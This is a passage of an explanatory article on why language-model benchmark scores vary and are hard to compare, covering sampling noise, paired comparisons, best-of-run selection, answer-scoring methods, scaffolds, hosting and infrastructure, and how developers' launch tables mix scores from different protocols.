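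NIST also gives an example in which the balance between the two kinds of luck differs by task. Several models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading tables and spotting invalid arguments. The models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. Extra runs would therefore help more on the arguments task, and extra questions more on the tables task.

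### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises both scores. Much of this luck cancels out when a tester subtracts one score from the other, so treating the two scores as unrelated exaggerates the uncertainty in the difference. A *paired comparison* avoids this by using the difference on each question.

Suppose model A got 12 more of the 198 questions right than model B, a lead of 6 points. The questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't affect the lead. If A got 20 questions right that B got wrong, and B got 8 right that A got wrong, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead is about 1 to 11 points. If those counts were 38 and 26 instead, the standard error would be 4.0 points, and the interval would run from about −2 to 14. The published scores could be the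 same in both cases, but only the first gives good evidence that A is better.

A reader can't do this calculation from a results table, because it requires the marks for each question. A developer can publish those marks without revealing the questions. Miller also suggests a more compact option of publishing the difference between two models' scores, its standard error and the correlation between their marks.

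Even a paired comparison can't detect small differences on a small benchmark. Miller calculated that, with 198 questions, two models would have to differ by 13.2 points with one run each, or 7.5 points with ten, for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% limit on false alarms. (Miller states a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but these figures correspond to about 0.33. A correlation of 0.5 would give 12.9 and 6.8 points.) A two-point lead on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better, even if the developer has averaged ten runs. Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions.

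### Publishing the best of several runs

Publishing only the highest of several scores tends to select a lucky one, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, and a standard error doesn't show this bias. Suppose a developer tests eight equally good configurations, and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points. The highest score will be on average 1.42 standard errors, or about 4 points, above the true value.

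In practice, the errors aren't independent, because all eight configurations answer the same questions. Unusually easy questions raise all eight scores, which doesn't help the developer choose a lucky one. If half of the variance comes from the shared questions, the expected exaggeration falls from about 4 points to 3. Averaging sixteen runs for each configuration would bring it below 1 point, since averaging reduces the luck that still differs between configurations.

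Published research sometimes uses the best of several results as the final score. *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems* (2025) tested models at several temperatures and took each model's highest pass@k. Chen and colleagues likewise chose GPT-Neo's best result from three temperatures. This is a reasonable form of elicitation, because some temperatures may work better than others. But the highest score then reflects both a better setting and better luck, and the reader can't tell how much each contributed.

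The solution is to choose the configuration on one set of questions and measure it on another. The International Network calls failing to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is to use two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

On GPQA-Diamond, that would leave only 40 to 59 questions for the final test. With 50 questions and a score of 77%, the standard error would be about 6 points, which is larger than the bias the split was meant to remove. A developer could instead tune on the 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set and keep all 198 Diamond questions for the final score. An easier option is to run the winning configuration again and publish only the new result. This removes the luck in the first set of answers, but not the advantage of a prompt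 that happens to suit those questions.

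## How far does a score move when the setup changes?

Changing the setup can move a score by less than a point or by almost the whole scale. To judge a small movement, a reader needs to know how much the score varies when the setup stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. A model's single-run pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. A difference of two or three points between single runs on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a new setup had any effect.

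### What counts as the answer

The best-known case is LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models with downloadable weights, noticed that the model scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares eight models' scores from three programs: the benchmark makers' original code, HELM, and the leaderboard's version of lm-evaluation-harness. All three used the same questions, with five solved examples before each one.

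The programs differed in which text they treated as the model's answer. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and there are several ways to turn those probabilities into a choice between four options:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, ignoring every other token.
- HELM took the likeliest token from the whole vocabulary and marked it right only if it was the correct letter.
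- lm-evaluation-harness calculated the probability of each complete option, with its letter and all its words, and took the highest.

Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model rates A above the other three letters but below the word "Zygote". The original code marks the model right and HELM marks it wrong. Under the third method, the length and wording of the options also affect the result, because the model has to predict a whole sentence instead of one letter.

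| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The original code and HELM agreed to within 2.4 points on all eight models. lm-evaluation-harness gave the strongest models much lower scores and some of the weakest ones higher scores, which moved Falcon-40B from third place to first. All three used slightly different prompts, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the scoring method. But the scoring method is the likelier cause, because the original code and HELM produced similar scores despite their different prompts.

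Volunteers soon rewrote the MMLU test in lm-evaluation-harness to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. MMLU scores from different versions of lm-evaluation-harness may therefore be no more comparable than scores from different tools.

### One loss, two perplexities

Sometimes the model's output is identical and only the arithmetic differs. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so lower is better. Researchers often use it to check how much damage they did when they compressed a model to make it smaller. The calculation starts from the total loss L, which adds up how surprised the model was by each token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token). The tester then divides by the length of the text:

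perplexity per token = exp(L / number of tokens)

perplexity per word = exp(L / number of words)

Batzner and colleagues applied both formulas to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. From the same loss, Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A researcher could compress this model without harming it, measure 8.79 with lm-evaluation-harness, compare that with a published 5.47 and conclude that the compression had badly damaged the model.

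The gap depends on how a model splits words into tokens. Dividing the logarithms of the two scores shows that Llama-2-7B used about 1.28 tokens per word. An older model, OPT-6.7B, used only 1.05, so its scores were closer together, at 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word, because Llama's total loss is spread over more tokens. Anyone who knows the token and word counts can convert one score into the other, but most of the other differences in this section are harder to undo.

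### Prompts and temperature

Epoch AI tested the model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, always at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain that range because the test has so few questions, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated a single setup. A test this small can easily miss a real difference of several points, so prompts may still have an effect.

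Epoch AI concludes that prompts typically have a small effect on modern reasoning models' scores on simple benchmarks. Prompts used to matter more, and they still matter more for agents. The conclusion depends on the model understanding how to give its answer and having room to do so, which isn't always the case.

### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. They tested ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models with downloadable weights and four models trained for cybersecurity. They reconstructed each benchmark's test from its documentation and again from its published code, and looked for conflicts between the two. They split the setup into nine settings, from the prompt template to the rule for combining scores,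 and changed one at a time where possible. They tested marking rules by re-marking the same saved answers, which isolates a rule's effect exactly, but had to collect new answers to test a prompt or a token limit.

They found 15 kinds of fault, and every benchmark had at least two. The most dramatic ones kept a model from answering at all:

- RedSage-Bench told the model to stop at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts a new line while it is still reasoning, so it never reached an answer and scored 0.0%. Without this rule, and with enough room to finish, it scored 85.9%.
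- SecEval allowed five tokens per answer, but the service running GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. Every request failed. The scoring code then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.
- CyberMetric showed models the answer format as "ANSWER: X", with X standing for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X, two other models mostly returned nothing, and a fourth carried on writing the instructions. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the X.

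Marking rules changed scores just as much. On one task in CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. CTI-Bench leaves unreadable answers out of the total, so the model scored 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. On RedSage-Bench, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the correct answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. RedSage-Bench reports both numbers but doesn't identify either as the main one.

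The problem behind the LLaMA scores turned up again on RedSage-Bench. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2%. When they took the answers from the models' written replies, Gemma-4 fell to 45.7% and Qwen3.6 rose to 85.9%. Changing the method reversed the models' ranking, so a tester can't correct for the choice of method by adding a fixed number of points.

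Even sampling settings, which hardly mattered in Epoch AI's test, moved Primus-Merged's score on CyberMetric by 40 points. The CyberMetric paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its code in effect makes the model always pick the most likely token. Switching between the two settings changed whether the model's answer was marked correct on 274 of the 500 questions, largely because it changed how often the model followed the answer format.

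These are extreme cases, and the audit's medians are often much lower:

| What changed | Models affected | Largest change, in points | Median change among affected models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for finding the answer in a reply | 8 of 10 | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Option probabilities or written answers | 8 of 10 | 40.9 | 2.8 |
| Plain prompt, solved examples or step-by-step reasoning | 10 of 10 | 40 | 7 |
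| Strict or lenient marking when naming an attacker | 10 of 10 | 70 | 33.5 |

In the first two rows, most models' scores barely change, while one or two collapse. A score near zero, when similar models score much higher, is therefore reason to suspect a faulty setup before a lack of knowledge. In the last row, the change affects every model because the scoring rules differ on what counts as a correct answer. Some give credit for naming a group related to the real attacker.

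Berriche and colleagues then ran all the benchmarks with settings as uniform as the tasks allowed, and used a model to mark the answers. Average scores rose on every benchmark, by 1.3 to 32.9 points. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark; GPT-5.4 was the exception. On the 100 computer-security questions from MMLU, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other. All four specialist models dropped three to seven places on these questions.

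The ten models' new scores on those 100 questions all lay between 74% and 90%, so a difference of a few points could move a model several places. To check whether luck in the choice of questions could explain the shifts, the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times. Every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. The researchers didn't repeat the runs, so the check doesn't cover chance variation in the models' answers.

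The uniform setup isn't the only correct one either. The researchers list four of their choices, including how to treat unreadable answers, where another tester could reasonably have decided differently. Of the 72 settings in the audit (nine for each benchmark), the benchmarks' own documentation left out 36 and conflicted with the published code on another eight. Two careful testers following the same instructions could therefore run different tests.

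The audit covers only cybersecurity, which the researchers chose partly because its faults are easy to spot. Line breaks, token limits and unreadable answers can cause the same trouble in other fields, but the audit doesn't show how often they do.

### The company that runs the model

The choice of hosting company affects scores too. Epoch AI ran several models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else the same. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived at once, and some had lower limits on reply length than they advertised. gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some of these questions, so Epoch AI had to drop the hosts with lower limits.

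Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For the scores on its own benchmarking site, it normally repeats a run until there are no errors. The experiment therefore measures how much a bad host can distort scores when the tester doesn't look for errors, and probably overstates the effect on carefully checked results.

The software interface that carries the requests can matter even when nothing fails. According to MiniMax (2025), the developer of the model MiniMax-M2, the widely used Chat Completions interface from OpenAI has no way to send a model's earlier reasoning back to it. At each step of an agent's work, the model can see what it did but not why. MiniMax compared its model's scores with and without the earlier reasoning:

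| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI cites the 23-point gap as a reason to choose the interface carefully. It calls the benchmark tau-bench, but MiniMax's figure is for the successor, Tau². MiniMax has an interest in these numbers because it recommends its own interface in the same post, and it doesn't report how many runs it averaged. The coding difference is small enough to be luck, given what Bjarnason and colleagues found for identical setups. The 23-point gap is much harder to dismiss, and the explanation makes sense because a long conversation gives a model many chances to lose track of its plan.

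Testers who try to be fair by using one interface for every model can therefore put some models at a disadvantage if the interface discards something that only those models need.

Repeating an old test with the same tool can also go wrong. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each answer's score with HELM's official records. They couldn't compare scores on one benchmark, about matching product listings, because data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the two runs used different questions. On a reasoning benchmark, the official records for the model Pythia contained only empty replies, which scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched, as the researchers would expect from random sampling.

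An 8% mismatch can move the overall score by less than 8 points, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The changed questions and empty replies are more worrying, because nobody could have found them from the overall scores. Batzner and colleagues found them because HELM had published the individual answers.

### Scaffolds

An agent's score often depends more on the scaffold than on anything else the tester chooses. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang and colleagues cite a larger difference from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where one model's score on a shortened version of the same benchmark differed by nearly 48 points between scaffolds. These figures are maximums, so an ordinary change of scaffold may move a score less. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores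 in the five scaffolds of Harness-Bench were only 3.3 points apart.

Some of the largest gaps appear when a model can't use the tools it is given. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. Some models often failed to call Epoch AI's tools correctly, and each failure ended the attempt. A low score can therefore mean that a model can't fix the bug or that it can't use a particular editing tool. Brand and Denain also note that some scaffolds generate several solutions and submit the best one. Part of the apparent advantage of these scaffolds therefore comes from best-of-n selection, which costs more per task.

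Testers also improve their scaffolds over time. Epoch AI warns on its SWE-bench Verified page that it upgraded its scaffold significantly in February 2026, so its scores from before then may not be comparable with its later ones.

Changing the scaffold can raise one model's score and lower another's, so it can also change how models rank. Batzner and colleagues found an example in published results for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the findings of scientific papers. They compared Claude Code with CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark, using two closely related models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. Claude Code was cheaper with both models, but it substantially raised the accuracy of one and lowered the accuracy of the other.

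Newer models show a similar pattern. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) tests agents on 70 web-development problems, with three runs of each. In the OpenHands scaffold, Qwen3.8 Max succeeded 57.6% of the time and Kimi K3 56.7%, which is practically a tie. In a second scaffold, Qwen3.8 Max scored 56.7% and Kimi K3 only 45.7%. A reader who saw only the second pair would think Qwen3.8 Max was far ahead.

Luck may account for some of this. Across its three runs in OpenHands, Kimi K3 solved 65.7% of the problems at least once but not every time. If its results vary as much in the second scaffold, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the 11-point drop is probably real. It is less certain that Kimi K3 depends more on the scaffold than Qwen3.8 Max does, because the gap between the two models' changes is 10 points, with a standard error of nearly 6.

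*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* compared three models in four scaffolds on tau-bench and also got different rankings. But it used only 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so a single task is worth 6.7 points. In three of the scaffolds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by exactly one task. The results show how easily the order of a small leaderboard can change, but they are weak evidence about which scaffold suits which model.

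### Memory, time and tokens

The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model at six resource levels, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than at the recommended amount, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

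At the strictest resource setting, the system shut down any container that exceeded its memory limit even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by only 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4, because agents had started to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory.

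One task, for example, requires a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. Models that take the second approach are more likely to succeed under a tight memory limit, so the choice of limit can favour one model over another.

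The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. In a test of 227 problems with ten attempts each, the score rose by 1.54 points when the tasks had five times the usual memory. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the setups are known to match.

Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose the limits for version 4.0, which gives agents eight hours for every task. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. When an update changes the first part of the version number, testers have to rerun the benchmark, but when it changes only the second part, they can regrade their saved results.

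More resources don't always raise scores much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found only weak gains on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, when models had larger token budgets and could resubmit their work. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, but the paper can't rule out a problem with the judge or with the single scaffold it used.

### When the ranking changes too

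Rewording prompts or making moderate changes in memory usually moves a current model's score by a few points, which is hard to distinguish from chance on a test of a few hundred questions. A new scaffold can easily move the score by 10 points or more. The largest shifts, of 40 points or more, mostly come from answers that the model couldn't finish or the scoring code couldn't parse, and from differences in the rules for what counts as correct.

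A large shift doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If model A leads model B, then

new lead = old lead + effect on A − effect on B

A change in setup affects the gap between two models only if it moves their scores by different amounts. In the 2023 MMLU case, LLaMA 65B led Falcon-40B by 6.6 points in HELM. Switching to lm-evaluation-harness lowered LLaMA's score by 14.9 points but Falcon's by only 4.4, which put Falcon ahead by 3.9 points.

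Repairing a benchmark can change scores a lot while leaving the ranking of agents mostly the same. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a similar result from Ndzomga, who studied 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing scaffolds made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable.

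This fits with the reversals in CORE-Bench and JoyFrontBench, because models ranked next to each other can swap places even when the overall order is stable. If every model can work in the new setup, the ranking across a wide range of models is fairly likely to hold, but the order of two models a point or two apart is not. Buyers often care most about models that close together.

*Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (Lam, Li and Lyu, 2026) examines such reversals among programs that turn a written description into a 3D room. Evaluators usually score a room by having an image-and-text model rate how well a picture of it matches the description. Lam, Li and Lyu scored the same 300 rooms, which six programs had made from 50 descriptions, using 19 rating models and 387 combinations of camera, lighting, picture and caption settings.

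In one part of the study, the researchers repeated a published method that scores each room from an overhead view, then tried 15 similar setups, each with a different camera angle or a slightly different caption. The six programs form 15 pairs, and in 11 of them at least one of these setups reversed the order of the two programs' scores. Five of the 11 pairs include Reason-3D, which measures camera angles the opposite way from the others, so its pictures may not have shown the same view. The order reversed in six of the ten pairs without Reason-3D.

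Across the full study, 18 of the 19 rating models changed their top program in at least one setup. Lam and colleagues made 110,295 comparisons, so some reversals would occur by chance, and after they corrected for this, no individual reversal was statistically significant. The instability itself is easy to reproduce, since all 19 rating models changed their top program when tested with 50 new descriptions. Lam and colleagues estimate that confirming one particular reversal would take roughly 75 to 100 descriptions. The published top program depends on the camera and caption, but the study doesn't show that any other program is better.

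The researchers also asked 20 people to compare pairs of pictures. In 14 of 25 pairs that showed the same room from different angles, people had no clear preference, yet one of the rating models typically scored the two pictures 1.73 points apart. The same model typically scored intact rooms and rooms with scrambled furniture only 1.38 points apart, although people picked the intact room 82% of the time when they expressed a preference. The difference between 1.73 and 1.38 could be due to chance, but changes in camera angle that left people with no clear preference moved the score about as much as scrambling the furniture did.

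## Can the scores in model launch tables be compared?

When a developer announces a model, it usually publishes a *launch table* comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of its older models and its rivals' models. The developer often tests its own model and copies the other scores from elsewhere, so a row that looks like the result of a single experiment may combine several. Even one company's scores for its own models may not be comparable, since companies change their testing protocols between releases.

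### SWE-bench Verified, from release to release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported SWE-bench Verified scores for several generations of models, and Anthropic changed its protocol several times. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For the Claude 4 models, it removed the planning tool, turned off reasoning and went from 489 tasks to all 500. It seems to have kept this setup through Claude Opus 4.5, whose score is an average of five runs. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs. For Opus 4.7, it went back to five runs and set reasoning effort to the maximum.

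A *system card* is the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and safety. The Opus 4.6 system card has a table of SWE-bench Verified scores for several models, but only two of them, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, were tested with the same protocol.

OpenAI's protocol changed less. It used the same 477-task subset from o3-mini until September 2025. It averaged four runs for o3-mini, but left the number of runs out of many of its announcements. Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5. For Gemini 3 it published a methodology document, which lists ten runs and three tools: a command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting the answer.

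Some of these changes matter more than others. Extra runs only reduce the random variation in a score. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly what Bjarnason and colleagues found, averaging five runs reduces it to about 0.7 and averaging 25 reduces it to 0.3. The 11 tasks missing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test could have moved its score by 2.2 points at most. Reasoning and tools can have a much larger effect, and its size is hard to predict. Any difference between the scores of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 therefore reflects both the change of model and the switch to reasoning.

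Other benchmarks had similar changes. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took a majority vote among 64 answers for its o1 model and among eight for o3. For GPT-5, it seems to have dropped the vote and let the model use tools.

OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after deciding that its scores were no longer a good measure of coding ability. Other developers kept reporting scores on it for a while. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which covers the first Muse Spark model, describes a score averaged over 15 attempts per problem, with repaired tests for five tasks. The reference solution had failed the tests in three of these tasks, and the other two needed internet access that Meta's systems lacked. Five tasks are worth one percentage point, so the repairs can't have changed the score much. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covered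 three related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal, but not Verified.

### Four launches in one week

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported Meta's release the next day and noted that Google and OpenAI had also made major announcements that week. Google's new model was Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's was GPT-6 Astra. All four companies published a score on version 1.1 of DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks.

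In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the four announcements and concluded that their scores didn't come from one controlled experiment. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) summarises how Meta ran its test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a general rule for its scores.

| Model | Score | What is known about the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic's average of five runs at maximum effort; scaffold not stated |
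| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Also on Datacurve's leaderboard, which uses mini-SWE-agent for every model |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta's own run at maximum effort with mini-SWE-agent; no margin of error |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI's highest score at any effort level; scaffold and number of runs not stated |

One task is worth 0.9 points, so the top three scores are within two tasks of each other. That gap is too small to justify ranking any of those three models above the others. OpenAI's rule may also have raised its score slightly.

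Fable 5.1 is further behind, by the equivalent of seven to nine tasks. Anthropic partly blames the hidden tests. It read the failed attempts and found some in which the model had done more than the task required, for example by checking for invalid input, and had failed tests written for one particular solution. Anthropic may be right, but it doesn't say how many attempts this affected, and every other model faced the same tests.

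Muse Spark's 75.4% comes from a "max" reasoning mode that customers couldn't use at launch because Meta was holding it back for more safety testing. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that Artificial Analysis tested the best mode customers could use and gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, an average over many benchmarks. That score tied with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 came first with 66, although it had the lowest of the four DeepSWE scores. The two results don't contradict each other, because the index covers many kinds of work besides coding.

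### Copied scores

Marie traced many of the scores for rival models in these tables to their sources. Google and Meta took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard. On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's table has the same three scores for Claude models (65.0, 63.8 and 63.6) as Anthropic's.

Copying a competitor's published score can be fairer than running its model in an unfamiliar setup, but Marie objects to the unequal treatment that often accompanies copying. The new model may get the latest scaffold, the highest effort setting and a search for the best configuration, while its rivals' scores are older or rounded. Meta's rule for the first Muse Spark partly corrected this. On most benchmarks, Meta ran its rivals' models itself and reported the higher of its own result and the rival's published score. For coding and agent benchmarks, it used the published score if there was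 one.

Copied scores can lose precision. Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, lists a DeepSWE score of 74.0 for Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, but OpenAI's table lists 73.7. According to Tenten, the leaderboard showed 74%, so someone probably added a decimal place to a rounded number. The software company Vellum found the same 74.0 in Google's table, where Gemini 3.8 Flash is 0.3 points behind Opus 5. In OpenAI's table, Gemini has 73.8 and is 0.1 points ahead. Neither gap is meaningful, but a reader who looks only at which model scored higher will get a different answer from each table.

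A row can also combine scores from different testers. OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 67.4% on DeepSWE and the older Fable 5 at 69.9%, which makes the newer model look worse. The first score matches Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1. That card has no DeepSWE score for Fable 5, so the second score came from somewhere else. Readers can't tell from the row whether the model got worse or the protocols differed.

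Launch tables can change after publication. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Marie and Vellum both recorded OpenAI's table as listing 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, the same scores as in Anthropic's table. OpenAI's page has also shown 52.6% and 44.5% for those models, and 57.9% instead of 57.7% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI apparently revised the row, but none of its footnotes mentions a change. Anyone quoting a launch table should therefore note the date they viewed it.

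### One model with several scores

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. Each task has several checkpoints. The *partial* score is the average share of credit earned, while the *strict* score is the share of tasks in which the agent reached every checkpoint. An agent that reached four out of five equal checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 80% and a strict score of 0%.

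By September, Opus 5 had at least five published scores on this benchmark:

| Publisher | Score | Rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | Partial | August 2026 release, with later fixes by the benchmark's makers and by Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 39.6% | Strict | The same |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | Partial | A subset that works without internet access |
| Meta | 68.3% | Partial | Version not stated on the product page |
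| Meta | 31.4% | Strict | Version not stated on the product page |

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, warns that its scores can't be compared with earlier ones because the task files are new. Anthropic therefore reran its own older models and left its rivals' cells in the table empty. Marie found that Google still copied the 75.4% into its table for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That comparison is fair only if Google tested Gemini on the same revised tasks.

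In a footnote, OpenAI rejected Anthropic's score because of its "modified tasks and modified grading" and instead gave one that the benchmark's makers had reproduced themselves. Anthropic reported its fixes to the makers, and the fixes may well improve the benchmark. But if each developer repairs a benchmark in its own way, their scores come from slightly different tests.

The choice of Opus 5 score can change which model appears to be ahead. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline subset, which is 2.8 points below the 75.4% Anthropic reported for Opus 5 but 2.4 points above the Opus 5 score in OpenAI's table. Gaps between models in the same table were steadier in this case. Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.6 points in Meta's table and 4.5 in OpenAI's, even though the scores differed between the tables.

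The published scores differ more on AutomationBench, a benchmark from the software company Zapier in which agents carry out business tasks across simulated apps. Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table but 50.3% in Meta's, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score was 19.6% in the first and 46.7% in the second. Anthropic's scores for its own models come from Zapier's leaderboard, which uses private tasks and counts a task as passed only if the agent meets every condition. Meta's product page lists its scores without a scoring rule.

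Partial credit is one possible explanation. Artificial Analysis runs a version of AutomationBench in which an agent's score is the share of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks something it should have left alone. A rule like this could easily raise scores by 20 points or more, but nothing on Meta's page confirms that Meta used one.

Readers should not compare scores across the two tables until someone explains the gap between them. Opus 5 appears in both. It scores slightly higher than Muse Spark 1.3 (49.6%) in Meta's table but lower than Fable 5.1 (31.4%) in Anthropic's, so Muse Spark's higher score doesn't show that it is better than Fable.

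### Judges, instructions and safeguards

For HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations graded by a model, OpenAI reran the Claude models instead of copying Anthropic's scores. Anthropic had used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and OpenAI used GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's run, Fable 5.1 fell from 62.1% to 58.1%, Fable 5 from 63.3% to 60.9% and Opus 5 from 59.8% to 56.4%. The order stayed the same, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 grew from 1.3 points to 5.3.

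The companies did not necessarily choose judges that favor their own models. Artificial Analysis also uses GPT-5.4 for this benchmark, and OpenAI describes its method as the intended one. The choice of judge may not explain the whole difference in scores, because the two companies' methods could have differed in other details. In OpenAI's row, the same judge scored Astra and the Claude models, which makes the row a better comparison than one with copied scores would have been.

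Anthropic and OpenAI prompted their models differently on the coding benchmark FrontierCode, which fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even if the change is useful. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes made small unrequested changes and that asking it to be brief reduced them, but it published the score it got without that request. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. It based this instruction on one already used in Codex, its coding product, and says it didn't tune the wording for the benchmark.

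Astra scored 64.5% on the larger version of FrontierCode and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. The instruction could account for the whole 0.9-point difference. Both companies disclosed what they did, but readers have to open two documents to find out.

Safeguards are another setting that a table can leave out. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When the safeguards block Fable, an older Claude model may finish the task, or the attempt may count as a failure. On the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon, another model did some or all of the work in 11 of Fable's 324 attempts.

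Outside testers can miss such substitutions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when an older model answered for Fable 5 in Claude Code, the software recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. OpenAI's table has the opposite mismatch, because on two benchmarks the scores in its Fable columns come from Mythos. Using Mythos scores is sensible for measuring the model's ability, but most customers can only use Fable.

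### What a methodology document adds

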